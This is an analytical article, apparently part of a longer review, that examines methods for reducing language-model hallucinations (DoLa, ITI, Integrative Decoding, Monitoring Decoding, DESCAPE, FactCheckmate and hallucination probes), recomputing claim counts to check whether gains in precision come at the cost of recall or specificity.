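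On the Llama-1 biographies, both methods reduced incorrect facts much more than correct ones. DoLa's answers had 8.3 fewer incorrect facts and 2.0 fewer correct ones, so correct facts made up about 20% of the net loss. For ITI the figure was 28%. Cutting facts at random would have removed correct and incorrect ones in roughly equal numbers, so the answers' shorter length alone does not explain the gain. DoLa's advantage in F1@K lasts until K reaches about 44, and ITI's until about 24.

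The same two methods did badly on the Llama-1 medical questions. DoLa's answers had 2.7 fewer correct facts and 0.4 fewer incorrect ones. Correct facts made up 87% of the net loss but 63% of the facts in the original answers, so deleting the same number of facts at random would have removed fewer correct ones. ITI's answers lost correct and incorrect facts in almost the same proportion as random deletion would have, so precision barely changed.

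These are net changes between two separately written texts, so a missing fact is not necessarily one that the method rejected.

On fine-tuned Llama-2, DoLa raised precision on the medical questions but lowered it slightly on the biographies, even though biographies contain many names and dates. ITI added 6.3 correct facts and 0.6 incorrect ones to the Llama-2 biographies. This is a large gain in content, but it narrowly fails the strict-improvement test because incorrect facts also increased.

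DoLa's one strict improvement is on Llama-2-Chat, the version Meta trained for conversation, but on the same model it does worse on medical questions, adding 1.9 correct facts and 2.8 incorrect ones. F1@20 rises slightly there although precision falls, because the longer answers bring recall closer to 1. By the earlier measure of an answer's value to the reader, the longer answers are better only if c, the penalty for a false claim, is below about 0.7, which seems too low for medical advice.

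The team also applied DoLa to models they had already fine-tuned for factuality, and concluded that it usually improved accuracy further. On Llama-1 biographies, precision rose from 0.812 to 0.864, but correct facts fell from 14.81 to 12.44 and incorrect ones from 3.75 to 2.00. Correct facts made up more than half of the net loss, and estimated F1@20 fell from 0.77 to 0.72. On the medical questions, by contrast, correct facts rose from 10.88 to 11.47 and incorrect ones fell from 4.50 to 3.75.

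### How far the counts can be trusted

The samples are small, and probably smaller than the test sets suggest. In the paper's main table, 42 of the 44 average counts match multiples of 1/32 after rounding, which would be very unlikely unless most of them came from 32 answers. DoLa on Llama-1 has a reported average of 3.84 errors, which no whole number of errors across 59 biographies could produce.

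The tables give no error bars. If the number of correct facts has a standard deviation of five across biographies, which is only a guess, an average over 32 biographies has a standard error of about 0.9. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.25 if the samples are independent. Under these assumptions, the drop of 8.3 errors on Llama-1 is far larger than sampling noise would produce, but the gain of 2.0 correct facts on Llama-2-Chat could be noise.

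FActScore adds its own errors. Human raters put the fine-tuned Llama-1 model's accuracy at 58% on biographies and 66% on medical questions, while FActScore gave 67% and 53%. The team ran this check on the starting model and the factuality-tuned one, but not on DoLa or ITI.

The strict improvement from factuality tuning did not carry over to a later test. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the tuning to Llama 3.1 8B and scored 183 biographies. Incorrect facts fell from 31.57 to 23.97, but correct ones also fell, from 16.83 to 15.93. Their own training method reduced both further, to 15.24 incorrect and 12.16 correct.

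### Recent tests of DoLa

DoLa had almost no effect in the LongFact comparison that the next section describes. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on short factual questions, where each answer is either right or wrong. The test used Llama 3 8B Instruct and 4,422 questions, and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Each method had to keep about 97% of the correct answers. DoLa kept 97.1% and reduced confident errors by 8.3%, from 324 to 297.

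That trade-off may be worse than the percentages suggest. The model answered roughly half of the study's full set of 22,267 questions correctly. If its accuracy was similar here, losing 2.9% of the correct answers means losing about 64, compared with 27 fewer confident errors. DoLa may also have fixed less confident errors, which this count leaves out. But a wrong answer drops out of the count once its probability falls below 95%, even if the model's answer is still wrong.

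Huang and colleagues attribute the small effect to overconfidence appearing late in the network. In Mistral 7B, the gap between the top two tokens widened sharply in the last layers for both confident errors and confident correct answers, so a late change in the prediction did not indicate that the prediction was right. DoLa's plausibility rule probably contributes too. At its standard setting, the rule excludes every alternative to a token with a probability above 91%, and many tokens in a confident error will exceed that threshold.

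## Integrative Decoding: precision gains that survive a recall test and gains that do not

A language model that writes a person's biography several times will produce different versions, because it picks each word partly at random. Details it has learned well tend to recur, while guesses tend to vary, so a claim that appears in many samples is more likely to be true. Several methods use this pattern to improve a final answer without looking anything up. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these methods on the same prompts and reported both precision and recall, so readers can see which ones also lose true claims.

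### From choosing an answer to writing one

Agreement among samples is easiest to use as a signal when a question has one short answer. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a filter that compares the model's answer with k further samples, returns it if at least half of them agree, and otherwise abstains. Because the filter only returns or withholds the original answer, it can't correct a wrong one.

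Longer texts need to be compared in units smaller than the whole answer. Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, draw five candidates for the next sentence, keep the one whose words recur most in the others, and continue from there. On news summaries by Llama 2, human raters marked 74.7% of the resulting sentences as free of errors, compared with 69.0% for beam search, a standard decoding method. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) instead compares whole answers by how close their vector representations are, so paraphrases can count as agreement.

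Integrative Decoding doesn't pick from the candidates. It writes a new answer, token by token:

1. It samples k answers to the prompt.
2. It builds k inputs, each containing the prompt, one sampled answer, and the prompt again with an instruction to answer once more.
3. It runs all the inputs through the model in parallel, adds up the log-probabilities that they give each possible next token, and picks the token with the highest total.
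4. It appends that token to every input and returns to step 3.

If x is the prompt, r_j the j-th sampled answer and y_<t the text so far, then

next token = the y that maximizes Σ_j log p(y | x, r_j, x, y_<t), with j running from 1 to k

In the paper's illustration, the prompt asks for a biography of Harry Potter. Two of the four samples say he was born on July 31, one says May 28, and one gives only a year. When the new answer reaches "Born on", the inputs containing the July samples make "July" more likely, and it gets the highest combined score.

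Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so one very low value can keep a token from being chosen. Suppose three samples credit a scientist with three different algorithms, and each algorithm's name has a probability of 0.6 in the input that mentions it and 0.01 in the other two. Its product is 0.00006. A general word with a probability of 0.1 in all three inputs has a product of 0.001, so it is chosen over the names even though it isn't the top choice in any input. The formula can therefore favour vaguer wording when the samples disagree about details.

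With four samples, the method took about 11 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, while the two baselines that check facts one at a time took 71 and 82 times as long as ordinary decoding.

### Similar precision, very different recall

The hardest of the three tests used 120 prompts from LongFact, which ask for long, detailed descriptions. One model split each answer into atomic claims, and GPT-4 judged whether each was true. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Greedy decoding, the baseline, always takes the most probable next token. The last two columns are estimates of the number of supported claims (recall times 128) and the total number of claims (supported claims divided by precision).

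| Method | How it produces the final answer | Precision | Recall at 128 | F1@128 | Supported (est.) | Unsupported (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Writes one answer | 90.0 | 70.7 | 78.8 | 90.5 | 10.1 |
| Universal self-consistency | Asks the model to pick the most consistent sample | 89.7 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 91.9 | 10.6 |
| Self-endorsement, selection (SE-SL) | Picks the sample whose facts the others best support | 92.5 | 68.0 | 77.7 | 87.0 | 7.1 |
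| Self-endorsement, regeneration (SE-RG) | Rewrites from well-supported facts | 91.8 | 47.7 | 62.0 | 61.1 | 5.5 |
| Fine-grained self-consistency (FSC) | Rewrites from segments the samples share | 92.5 | 47.3 | 60.2 | 60.5 | 4.9 |
| Self-reflection | Rewrites from what the model judges correct | 89.4 | 46.1 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 7.0 |
| Integrative Decoding | Writes token by token from all samples | 92.2 | 77.7 | 83.6 | 99.5 | 8.4 |

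FSC and Integrative Decoding raise precision by 2.5 and 2.2 points, but their F1 scores differ by more than 23 points. FSC's answers contain about 30 fewer supported claims than the greedy answers and only 5 fewer unsupported ones. Supported claims make up about 85% of the net loss and 90% of the claims in the greedy answers, so cutting claims at random would have done only slightly worse. FSC's answers are better on the earlier measure of reader value only if a false claim does nearly six times as much harm as a true one does good.

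SE-SL reaches the same precision as FSC but loses much less content, about 3.5 supported claims and 3 unsupported ones. It returns one of the samples unchanged, so it has no rewriting step that could drop content.

The three methods that rewrite an answer from extracted material all lose about a third of the supported claims. SE-RG, by Wang, Song and colleagues, avoided this loss on Llama 2 biographies, but those had only about 17 facts each, while the LongFact answers have about 100. A model may be able to include a dozen facts in a new text but start summarizing when there are a hundred.

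On these estimates, only Integrative Decoding strictly improves on greedy decoding, with 9 more supported claims and 1.6 fewer unsupported ones. It also used 16 samples, while the other methods used four to ten, partly because some must fit all the samples into one prompt.

### Five achievements per scientist

The second test was to list five major achievements of each of 128 computer scientists. GPT-4 judged each item using material from Wikipedia. Integrative Decoding raised Llama 3's average number of correct items per scientist from 1.28 to 2.00, and its accuracy from 26.6% to 42.0%.

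A fixed number of items makes deletion easy to spot. Deleting wrong items could also have raised accuracy to 42.0%, but it would have left about three items per list and still only 1.28 correct ones. Dividing correct items by accuracy gives about 4.8 items per list both before and after. Wrong items therefore fell from about 3.5 to 2.8 while correct ones increased, so the new lists contain correct items where the old ones had errors. (The division is necessary because the models sometimes listed fewer than five.)

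The fixed count also helps the methods that shortened the LongFact answers, because a rewrite that has to list five items can't get much shorter. SE-RG and self-reflection raised Llama 3's correct items to 1.60 and 1.62, although both had cut its supported claims by a third on LongFact.

Integrative Decoding can still make text vaguer, as the paper's example of the computer scientist David Waltz shows. Greedy decoding produced five false items, including the claim that he co-founded the company RapidMiner. Integrative Decoding got four out of five items right. The correct ones were that he was a pioneer in natural language processing, made significant contributions to machine learning algorithms, wrote numerous influential papers, and was a respected researcher who held positions at prominent institutions. Most of this would fit almost any well-known computer scientist. The gain from zero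 to four correct items reflects a real reduction in false statements, but a reader learns little about Waltz.

An example about Carroll Morgan is even less favourable. At least seven of the 16 samples mention his work on program verification, but Integrative Decoding left it out. Universal self-consistency and self-reflection kept it, and GPT-4 marked it as true. They scored one correct item each, while Integrative Decoding scored two for the less specific claims that he is a pioneer in computer science, particularly programming languages, and the author of several influential textbooks.

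The David Parnas example in the main text looks better. Greedy decoding got two items right, and Integrative Decoding got all five right. Those five include the specific idea of "information hiding", but also a general one about advancing software architecture theory. Three examples are too few to show how often vagueness explains the gain.

### Results on the other models

The effect has the same direction in all six models, but its size varies. Each cell shows greedy decoding first and Integrative Decoding second. The two columns of LongFact counts are again estimates.

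| Model | Correct items out of five | LongFact precision | F1@128 | Supported (est.) | Unsupported (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.81 → 0.87 | 88.1 → 89.0 | 80.5 → 82.1 | 96.8 → 99.2 | 13.1 → 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.28 → 2.00 | 90.0 → 92.2 | 78.8 → 83.6 | 90.5 → 99.5 | 10.1 → 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 → 1.11 | 91.2 → 91.8 | 72.2 → 77.7 | 78.2 → 87.7 | 7.5 → 7.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.45 → 1.74 | 90.0 → 91.7 | 69.1 → 74.8 | 73.1 → 82.2 | 8.1 → 7.4 |
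| Gemma 2 9B | 1.80 → 2.52 | 95.7 → 97.1 | 71.9 → 80.4 | 74.6 → 89.2 | 3.4 → 2.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1.44 → 1.81 | 87.2 → 89.2 | 72.5 → 75.9 | 80.3 → 85.0 | 11.8 → 10.3 |

Llama 2's gain on the scientists amounts to about eight more correct items across all 128 lists, which could easily be chance. Accuracy rose more in larger versions of the same model, by 2.5 points at 13 billion parameters and 12.1 points at 70 billion.

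The baselines are less consistent. SE-RG lost 13 to 23 points of LongFact recall on every model, while SE-SL never lost more than 3. FSC lost 24 points on GLM-4 but only 3 on Mistral. Self-reflection slightly raised both recall and F1 on Mistral but did badly on the other five models. DoLa, the layer-contrasting method, changed F1 by less than one point.

### Are the answers only longer?

Any method can raise its recall at 128 by writing more, since the greedy answers average fewer than 100 supported claims. Cheng and colleagues take the higher recall as a sign that their method draws out more of the model's knowledge. They don't publish answer lengths, but the estimated total number of claims is higher with Integrative Decoding on all six models, with increases ranging from about 1.5% on Llama 2 to 18% on Gemma 2.

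Length could explain most of the added supported claims. If the extra claims had been exactly as accurate as the greedy answers, Llama 3 would have gained 6.6 supported claims and 0.7 unsupported ones. It actually gained 9.0 supported claims and lost 1.6 unsupported ones. By this calculation, length accounts for roughly three quarters of Llama 3's added supported claims, around 60% of those for Llama 2 and GLM-4, and more than 90% for Mistral and Gemma 2.

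So the higher recall mostly reflects longer answers. The assumption overstates the effect of length, though, because answers usually become less precise as they get longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes this mainly to models running out of facts they know reliably. Integrative Decoding added claims and raised precision, which asking for a longer answer would not normally do.

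The appendix repeats the F1 comparison with K at about 96 and 178. Integrative Decoding improves on greedy decoding by 3.8 points for GLM-4 at the lower value, 3.4 at 128 and 2.8 at the higher one, and by 7.7 to 8.5 points for Gemma 2, so its advantage doesn't depend on K being exactly 128. The gap between methods does depend on how many supported claims the reader wants. At K = 64, Llama 3's estimated scores are roughly 0.94 with FSC and 0.96 with Integrative Decoding. They are close because FSC's shorter answers already contain about 60 supported claims.

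Neither calculation separates the effect of the decoding rule from that of its prompt. The LongFact prompt for Integrative Decoding includes an instruction to "try to add more details" to the sampled answer. The greedy prompt also includes a request for as many details as possible, but there is no previous answer to build on. With self-reflection and FSC, the instructions are instead to extract or merge what is already there. A fairer control would be to give the model one sampled answer with the same instruction and report recall. Cheng and colleagues did vary the number of samples from 1 to 16 on the scientists, and accuracy generally kept rising. Since the instruction stayed the same, the additional samples must have contributed to that rise.

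The LongFact counts are also less reliable than those for the scientists. GPT-4 judged each claim without a reference text, relying on its training, and the scoring procedure has no step for removing repeated or irrelevant claims. In the paper's example about the tennis player Maria Sharapova, the new answer ends with a list that repeats her birth date, birthplace and 36 singles titles. It also gives her number of Grand Slam titles as five in one place and four in another. The greedy answer repeats some facts too, but if the new answers contained on average nine more repeated true claims than the greedy ones, that alone would account for Llama 3's whole gain in supported claims.

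### Errors that the samples share

Agreement between samples can't correct a mistake that the model repeats across them. Nine of the 16 samples about Carroll Morgan link him to the programming language ALGOL or a variant of it, and the final answer credits him with significant contributions to ALGOL 60, which GPT-4 marked as false. For David Waltz, five samples mention an algorithm named after him but disagree about what it does. The final answer keeps the name and describes the algorithm as being for string matching, which is also wrong.

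In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on short trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. As Qwen and Llama models got larger, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

They also tested semantic entropy, a detector that groups samples by meaning and measures how spread out they are. Its AUROC is the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random correct one, with 0.5 being chance. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. Scores below chance are plausible because self-consistent errors are unanimous by definition, while correct answers sometimes vary. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in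 *Rethinking Hallucinations*, likewise conclude that detection techniques detect consistency, not correctness.

A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Integrative Decoding needs only the text of each sample, so some samples could come from another model. In these experiments, they all came from the model that wrote the final answer.

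## Monitors that act during generation: what their reported gains show

A second model can also correct text while the first is generating it. In *Monitoring Decoding*, Chang, Cao and Lin (2025) use a larger model to check a smaller one's text a few tokens at a time and replace tokens to which it assigns low probability. Other monitors read the generating model's activations. Most published results come from short questions, which can show that an answer became right but not whether a long answer lost true claims.

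### How Monitoring Decoding replaces tokens

In the main experiments, the method works on three tokens at a time:

1. The small model writes the next three tokens.
2. For each token, the method divides the larger model's probability by the small model's, then adds up the weighted ratios:

score = Σ w_s × p_large(y_s) / p_small(y_s)

3. If the score passes a threshold, the tokens stay.
4. If not, the method goes back to the last accepted text and tries the small model's two most probable next tokens. It extends each of them in the same way, keeping the two best-scoring paths at every step. After three tokens, the best path goes into the answer.

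A low ratio means the small model is much more confident than the larger one. If the small model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.9 and the larger model gives it 0.18, the ratio is 0.2. On easy tokens the two models roughly agree, so the ratio is close to 1.

The weight w_s is 1 divided by the number of tokens already written, which is meant to make early tokens count more. But the threshold is the sum of the same weights times a constant γ₀ between 0 and 1, so the weights nearly cancel, and three tokens pass if their average ratio is above about γ₀. A high ratio can offset a low one; for example, ratios of 0.2, 1 and 3 average 1.4.

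The method can't abstain or delete anything. It keeps the best path it finds, even if that path would fail the threshold too. It also can't use a token that the small model ranks third or lower. The small model's first choices are among the candidates, so the search can return the original tokens unchanged.

Chang and colleagues argue that a small subset of tokens causes hallucinations, but the share of tokens that the method resampled in their tests was not always small. It ranged from 10% for Llama 3 on maths problems to 39% for Gemma 2 on TruthfulQA.

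### More right answers to short questions

The baseline is the same small model with greedy decoding. The counts below are estimated from the published percentages and sample sizes, with the baseline first in each cell. The TruthfulQA column counts answers that were both true and informative.

| Small model (monitor) | TriviaQA, of 1,200 | NQ-Open, of 1,000 | GSM8K maths, of 1,319 | TruthfulQA, of 409 |
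|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (70B) | 778 → 865 | 366 → 405 | 319 → 363 | 155 → 180 |
| Llama 3 8B (70B) | 869 → 970 | 396 → 474 | 1,074 → 1,124 | 173 → 189 |
| Gemma 2 2B (27B) | 648 → 775 | 230 → 310 | 803 → 1,054 | 178 → 205 |

Deletion can't produce these gains, because a question counts as correct only if the response contains the right answer. The first three columns are good evidence that the method replaces wrong answers with right ones. They show net changes, though, so some right answers may have become wrong.

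Two things make the gains harder to interpret. On TriviaQA, a response counts as correct if the accepted answer appears anywhere in it, so a response that names two cities passes if either is right. This favours longer responses, and Chang and colleagues don't report length. They also don't report how the larger model does by itself. Gemma solved about 250 more maths problems with help from a model more than ten times its size, which may have been able to solve them alone.

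On TruthfulQA, the share of informative answers stayed at about 98% for Llama 2 and fell from 96.5% to 95.3% for Llama 3, so refusals don't explain the gains. (Gemma's figures are inconsistent. If 54.7% of its answers were truthful and 96.8% were informative, at least 51.5% were both, but the table gives 50.2%.) However, the informativeness test is lenient. The judge's prompt includes an example question about what ostriches do when threatened. The example answer, that ostriches are very intelligent and can learn to avoid danger by using their sense of smell, is labeled informative although it hardly answers the question.

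Integrative Decoding did worse in the same experiments than in its own paper. With four samples, it barely changed the joint TruthfulQA score on Llama 2 and lowered it on the other two models. On Gemma, the share of informative answers fell from 93.3% to 81.1%.

Chang and colleagues report no claim counts, no recall and no factual precision for long answers, so their results can't show whether Monitoring Decoding would make a biography more complete, less complete or just different.

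### DESCAPE: a large gain on one model

*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called DESCAPE. It measures how much each candidate token depends on a particular range of the model's own layers, and it does not use the larger model.

To find that stretch, the team switched off the MLP modules, which earlier research links to factual recall, in seven layers at a time. They chose the seven layers whose loss most reduced the probability of correct answers. The signal for a candidate token v is then

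δ(v) = log p(v) − log p_off(v)

where p_off is the token's probability with those modules switched off. Names, numbers and other factual tokens had high signals, and function words had signals near zero. Hallucinated tokens had unusually high signals more often than other tokens did.

Running the model twice for every token would be slow, so a small probe estimates δ. DESCAPE adds this estimate to beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the best. Each candidate token scores

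log p(v) − 0.5 × max(0, δ − 3) + 0.3 (the last term only if δ is at least 0.5 and below 3)

In one of the paper's examples, the question is which Northern European country has had the best scores in PISA, an international school test. Ordinary decoding answers Finland, and DESCAPE gives the reference answer, Estonia. If Finland had a probability of 0.40 and a signal of 5, and Estonia had 0.25 and 2, the penalty would multiply Finland's weight by 0.37, giving 0.15, and the bonus would multiply Estonia's by 1.35, giving 0.34, so Estonia would be chosen.

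The biography results differ sharply between models:

| FActScore | Greedy | Beam search | DESCAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.7 | 41.4 | 40.8 |

The paper gives no claim counts, recall or length for the biographies. The prompt specifies three to five sentences, which limits how much a method can cut but doesn't prevent it. If Llama's greedy biographies had 20 claims, about 9.4 of them supported, removing six unsupported claims would raise the supported share to about 67.2%. The remaining 14 claims would still fill three sentences at the rate of 4.4 claims per sentence that Min and colleagues found for ChatGPT. Such precise deletion seems unlikely, but a method could also reach that share by deleting fewer claims and adding some supported ones.

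The signal may not be responsible for most of the gain either. In a pilot with 100 samples, DESCAPE scored 57.8 with the penalty and bonus both set to zero and 61.6 with both on, a gain of 3.8 points. In the main results, it gained 22.3 points over ordinary beam search. The samples may differ, but the pilot suggests that other parts of the decoding procedure matter too.

The penalty also seems to affect Llama far more often. When Ryu and colleagues computed thresholds from the signals themselves, the median positive signal was 3.1 on Llama, just above the penalty threshold of 3 in the main experiments, and about 1.8 on Mistral and Qwen. So more than half of Llama's candidates with a positive signal would receive at least a small penalty, which could help explain why only Llama's score jumped. The penalty also risks making text vaguer, because a general word with a low signal and no penalty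 can be chosen over a specific name.

The shorter tests don't suggest that Llama simply wrote less. On TruthfulQA, its informative answers rose from 69.9% to 78.2% while truthful ones fell slightly, from 62.9% to 62.0%. On Natural Questions, its average answer grew from 12 tokens to 44, and the share of answers containing the accepted answer rose from 41.9% to 49.6%. On Mistral and Qwen, where length barely changed, that share rose by only 2.3 and 0.4 points. (These figures assume that the published table swaps its two dataset headings. As printed, some scores on this looser test would be lower than the exact-match scores, which can't happen on the same questions.)

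### When the new text changes the subject

After avoiding an unreliable name, a model may give the right name or write about something else. Both continuations can pass the monitor, because it checks whether the tokens look reliable, not whether they address the same point. Text about well-known subjects is also more likely to pass, so the search may favour it.

In Chang and colleagues' opening example, replacing the hallucinated token "24" with "It" is enough to make the response accurate. But "It" begins a different sentence, which may or may not contain the correct number.

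Ryu and colleagues print two biographies of George Washington that show the result more fully. The table matches the main claims.

| Greedy decoding | DESCAPE | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lived 1732–1799 | Gives exact dates of birth and death | More specific |
| Born in Westmoreland County, Virginia | Same | Kept |
| Came from a planter family | Names his parents | Replaced |
| Graduated from the College of William & Mary (false) | Nothing about education | Dropped |
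| Played a key role in the French and Indian War | Nothing about that war | Dropped |
| Led the Continental Army to victory | Commanded the Continental Army | Kept, less the victory |
| First president, 1789–1797 | Same | Kept |
| Was instrumental in drafting the Constitution | Nothing about the Constitution | Dropped |
| Nothing about retirement | Returned to Mount Vernon | Added |

Washington never went to college, so the first biography contains a clear error. The second omits the false claim without correcting it, and a reader who sees only that version can't tell that anything is missing. The totals alone would make this look like a successful correction, because the second biography drops one false claim and has about as many true ones. In a milder case, the greedy biography of Jacques Cousteau credits him with a United Nations award that began only after his death, and DESCAPE's version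 mentions a real Academy Award instead.

A true claim on a new subject counts as much toward precision, S and F1@K as a corrected claim, so these metrics can't be used to detect this kind of substitution or, likewise, vaguer wording.

Claim matching can detect topic substitution if the auditor matches claims by the question they answer. For each claim in the original text, the auditor writes down that question, such as where Washington studied, and looks for an answer in the new text. If there is none, the claim counts as dropped, even if a true claim on another subject replaced it. Many dropped false claims, many additions and few corrections would suggest topic substitution.

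The audit also needs a control, because even two ordinary samples from one model will cover different subjects. The auditor should compare the original with a second ordinary sample and check whether the monitored version leaves out more of the original than that sample does.

Questions with one answer leave a model much less room to change the subject, and Ryu and colleagues compared some results on such questions one by one. They tested DESCAPE on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The share of correct answers rose from 34.67% with beam search to 35.67%, and DESCAPE kept 84.62% of the answers that beam search had right. These percentages fit a sample of 300 questions, in which beam search got 104 right. DESCAPE kept 88 of those, lost 16 and gained 19 others, so the net gain of three came from 35 changes. Refusals rose from one to five.

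### FactCheckmate: win rates that reward "unknown"

An earlier method, *FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024), acts before the model writes its first token. After the model reads a question, a trained classifier uses the hidden states (internal activations) from that reading to predict whether the answer will be wrong. If it predicts an error, a second, small network adjusts the hidden state at the end of the question. This network was trained to move that state towards the one the model has after reading the correct answer.

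The classifier was right more than 70% of the time on average. The team tested the adjustment on Natural Questions and a set of medical exam questions, using models including Llama, Mistral and Gemma. GPT-4o compared each model's adjusted answers with its unadjusted ones. On Natural Questions, the simpler version of the adjustment won at least 60% of the comparisons for every model. Across versions, the average win rate was 34.4% higher than that of the original answers.

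The paper describes this as outputs being 34.4% more factual, but a win rate doesn't count correct answers. The judge was instructed to favour an answer that shows uncertainty over a wrong one. In one example, the original model named the wrong actor as a character's father in the sitcom *Boy Meets World*, while the adjusted model wrote "(Unknown)" and won. Some readers would prefer that answer too, but it is a refusal and adds no correct information.

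Alnuhait and colleagues chose a judge because exact matching gives no credit for partial corrections. If the right answer is "May 2024", they consider "May" better than "2025". That may be fair, but it means a win can be a correction, a vaguer answer or a refusal. The paper does not report precision, correct-answer counts, recall, length or informativeness for the adjusted answers.

The study does give some evidence on how often the method harms correct answers. In a check of 1,362 medical answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 185 were correct without the adjustment. The method intervened on nine of these and made two worse, which is a small loss. The team also credits the method with improving 672 wrong answers, but this is the number of errors the classifier detected, so it doesn't show how many became right.

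### Probes that stop, correct or retract

Newer probes flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on answers that Claude had labelled using web search. On long answers, their best probes caught about 70% of the unsupported entities while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones.

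The paper tested only one action, refusal, on SimpleQA's short factual questions. If any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped and said something like "I don't know". The paper gives the share of questions each model attempted and its accuracy on those, and multiplying the two gives the number of correct answers per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers lost |
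|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 | 55% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 | 71% |

Accuracy on attempted questions rose for every model, for example from 27.9% to 50.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. No model gained a correct answer, because stopping generation can't produce one. Obeso and colleagues call the loss of about half the correct answers impractical for users who want both accuracy and helpfulness. But the 70B model gave about 45 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions while losing about 12 correct ones. By the earlier measure of reader value, refusal is worthwhile for this model if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good.

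Stopping would lose much more correct content in a long answer. Suppose an answer names 80 real entities and 20 invented ones. At the rates above, the probe would flag 14 of the invented entities and 8 of the real ones, and the first flag would end the answer. Deleting only the flagged phrases would leave 72 real entities and 6 invented ones. The next section compares deleting flagged phrases with rewriting them.

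In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), when probes flag a claim, the model decides in a separate prompt whether to maintain, correct or retract it. The system then inserts the result into the answer before writing continues. This is only partly a decoding-time method, because the team also retrained the model, Gemma 3 12B, with rewards from further probes. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, as graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

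Direct repair accounts for a small part of that. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 of the 58 points to the retrained model hallucinating less, 13 to the interventions themselves, and 35 to the inserted corrections' effect on the text that follows. Of every 100 hallucinations the model still wrote, the probes caught 56. The system fixed about 12 of those, retracted 20 and mishandled 24. The training target was a 60:40 ratio of corrections to retractions, so many of the attempted corrections probably failed. Unlike silent removal, a retraction shows the reader which claim to distrust, though it doesn't supply the right fact.

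About 15% of the flags, or roughly 10 for every 56 hallucinations caught, fell on claims that were not hallucinations. The model could still keep those claims, so a false flag does not necessarily remove a correct claim.

The retrained model alone made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so its 10-point gain did not come from making fewer claims. With the interventions inserted, the average fell to 59.1. Prasad and colleagues think corrections in the text make the model more cautious. Whether that caution removed supported claims depends on how many hallucinations the original answers contained. If the 45 points from retraining and from the effect on later text mean 45% fewer hallucinated claims, the answers lost no supported claims on balance if at least 10 of the original 63.6 claims were hallucinated. If fewer were, some of the 4.5 missing claims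 must have been supported.

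## Delete, replace or rewrite: three repairs of the same answers

Once a checker has flagged a claim, a system can delete it, replace it with text from a source, or rewrite it. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a team at Leiden University tried all three on the same 916 answers with the same flags, so any difference in the results comes from the repair. The repairs happen after the model has finished writing, so this is not decoding-time correction. The study measures faithfulness to a supplied document, not truth.

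### The answers and their labels

The answers come from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the dataset with word-by-word error labels. Six language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarized news articles, and described restaurants and bars using data and customer reviews from Yelp. Two annotators marked the unsupported spans in each answer. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whole answers and 78.8% on spans.

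Some of the marked spans may be true. For example, a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards counts as a hallucination if the Yelp data doesn't mention cards.

### From a flagged answer to a repair

1. A detector, Llama 2 13B fine-tuned on RAGTruth's training data, reads each answer with its source and decides whether the answer contains anything unsupported. It flagged 916 of 2,700 test answers. Annotators had marked errors in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 answers with marked errors, which therefore got no repair.
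2. A rule-based splitter divides the flagged answers into 7,926 claims.
3. A verifier, Qwen2.5 32B, judges whether the source supports each claim. The support score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), using the probabilities the model gives to those two words. Claims that score below 0.50 go to repair. There were 3,014 of them, or 38%.
4. Deletion drops all of these claims. Source substitution tries the passage of the source that overlaps most with the claim. Rewriting asks a smaller Qwen model for a new version.
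5. An acceptance check looks for numbers, dates and names in the new text that are absent from the source, and runs the verifier again. If a rewrite fails, the system tries source substitution. If that fails too, it deletes the claim.

The repairs therefore overlap, and even the rewriting pipeline deleted more than half of the flagged claims.

| | Deletion | Source substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
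| Flagged claims rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Flagged claims replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Flagged claims deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Share of all claims kept | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Share of text kept | 64.3% | 74.8% (est.) | 80.1% |

The estimate is a weighted average of the study's separate figures for answers with and without marked errors. A claim counts as kept if anything replaced it, so these percentages measure how much material remained, not how much of the original content.

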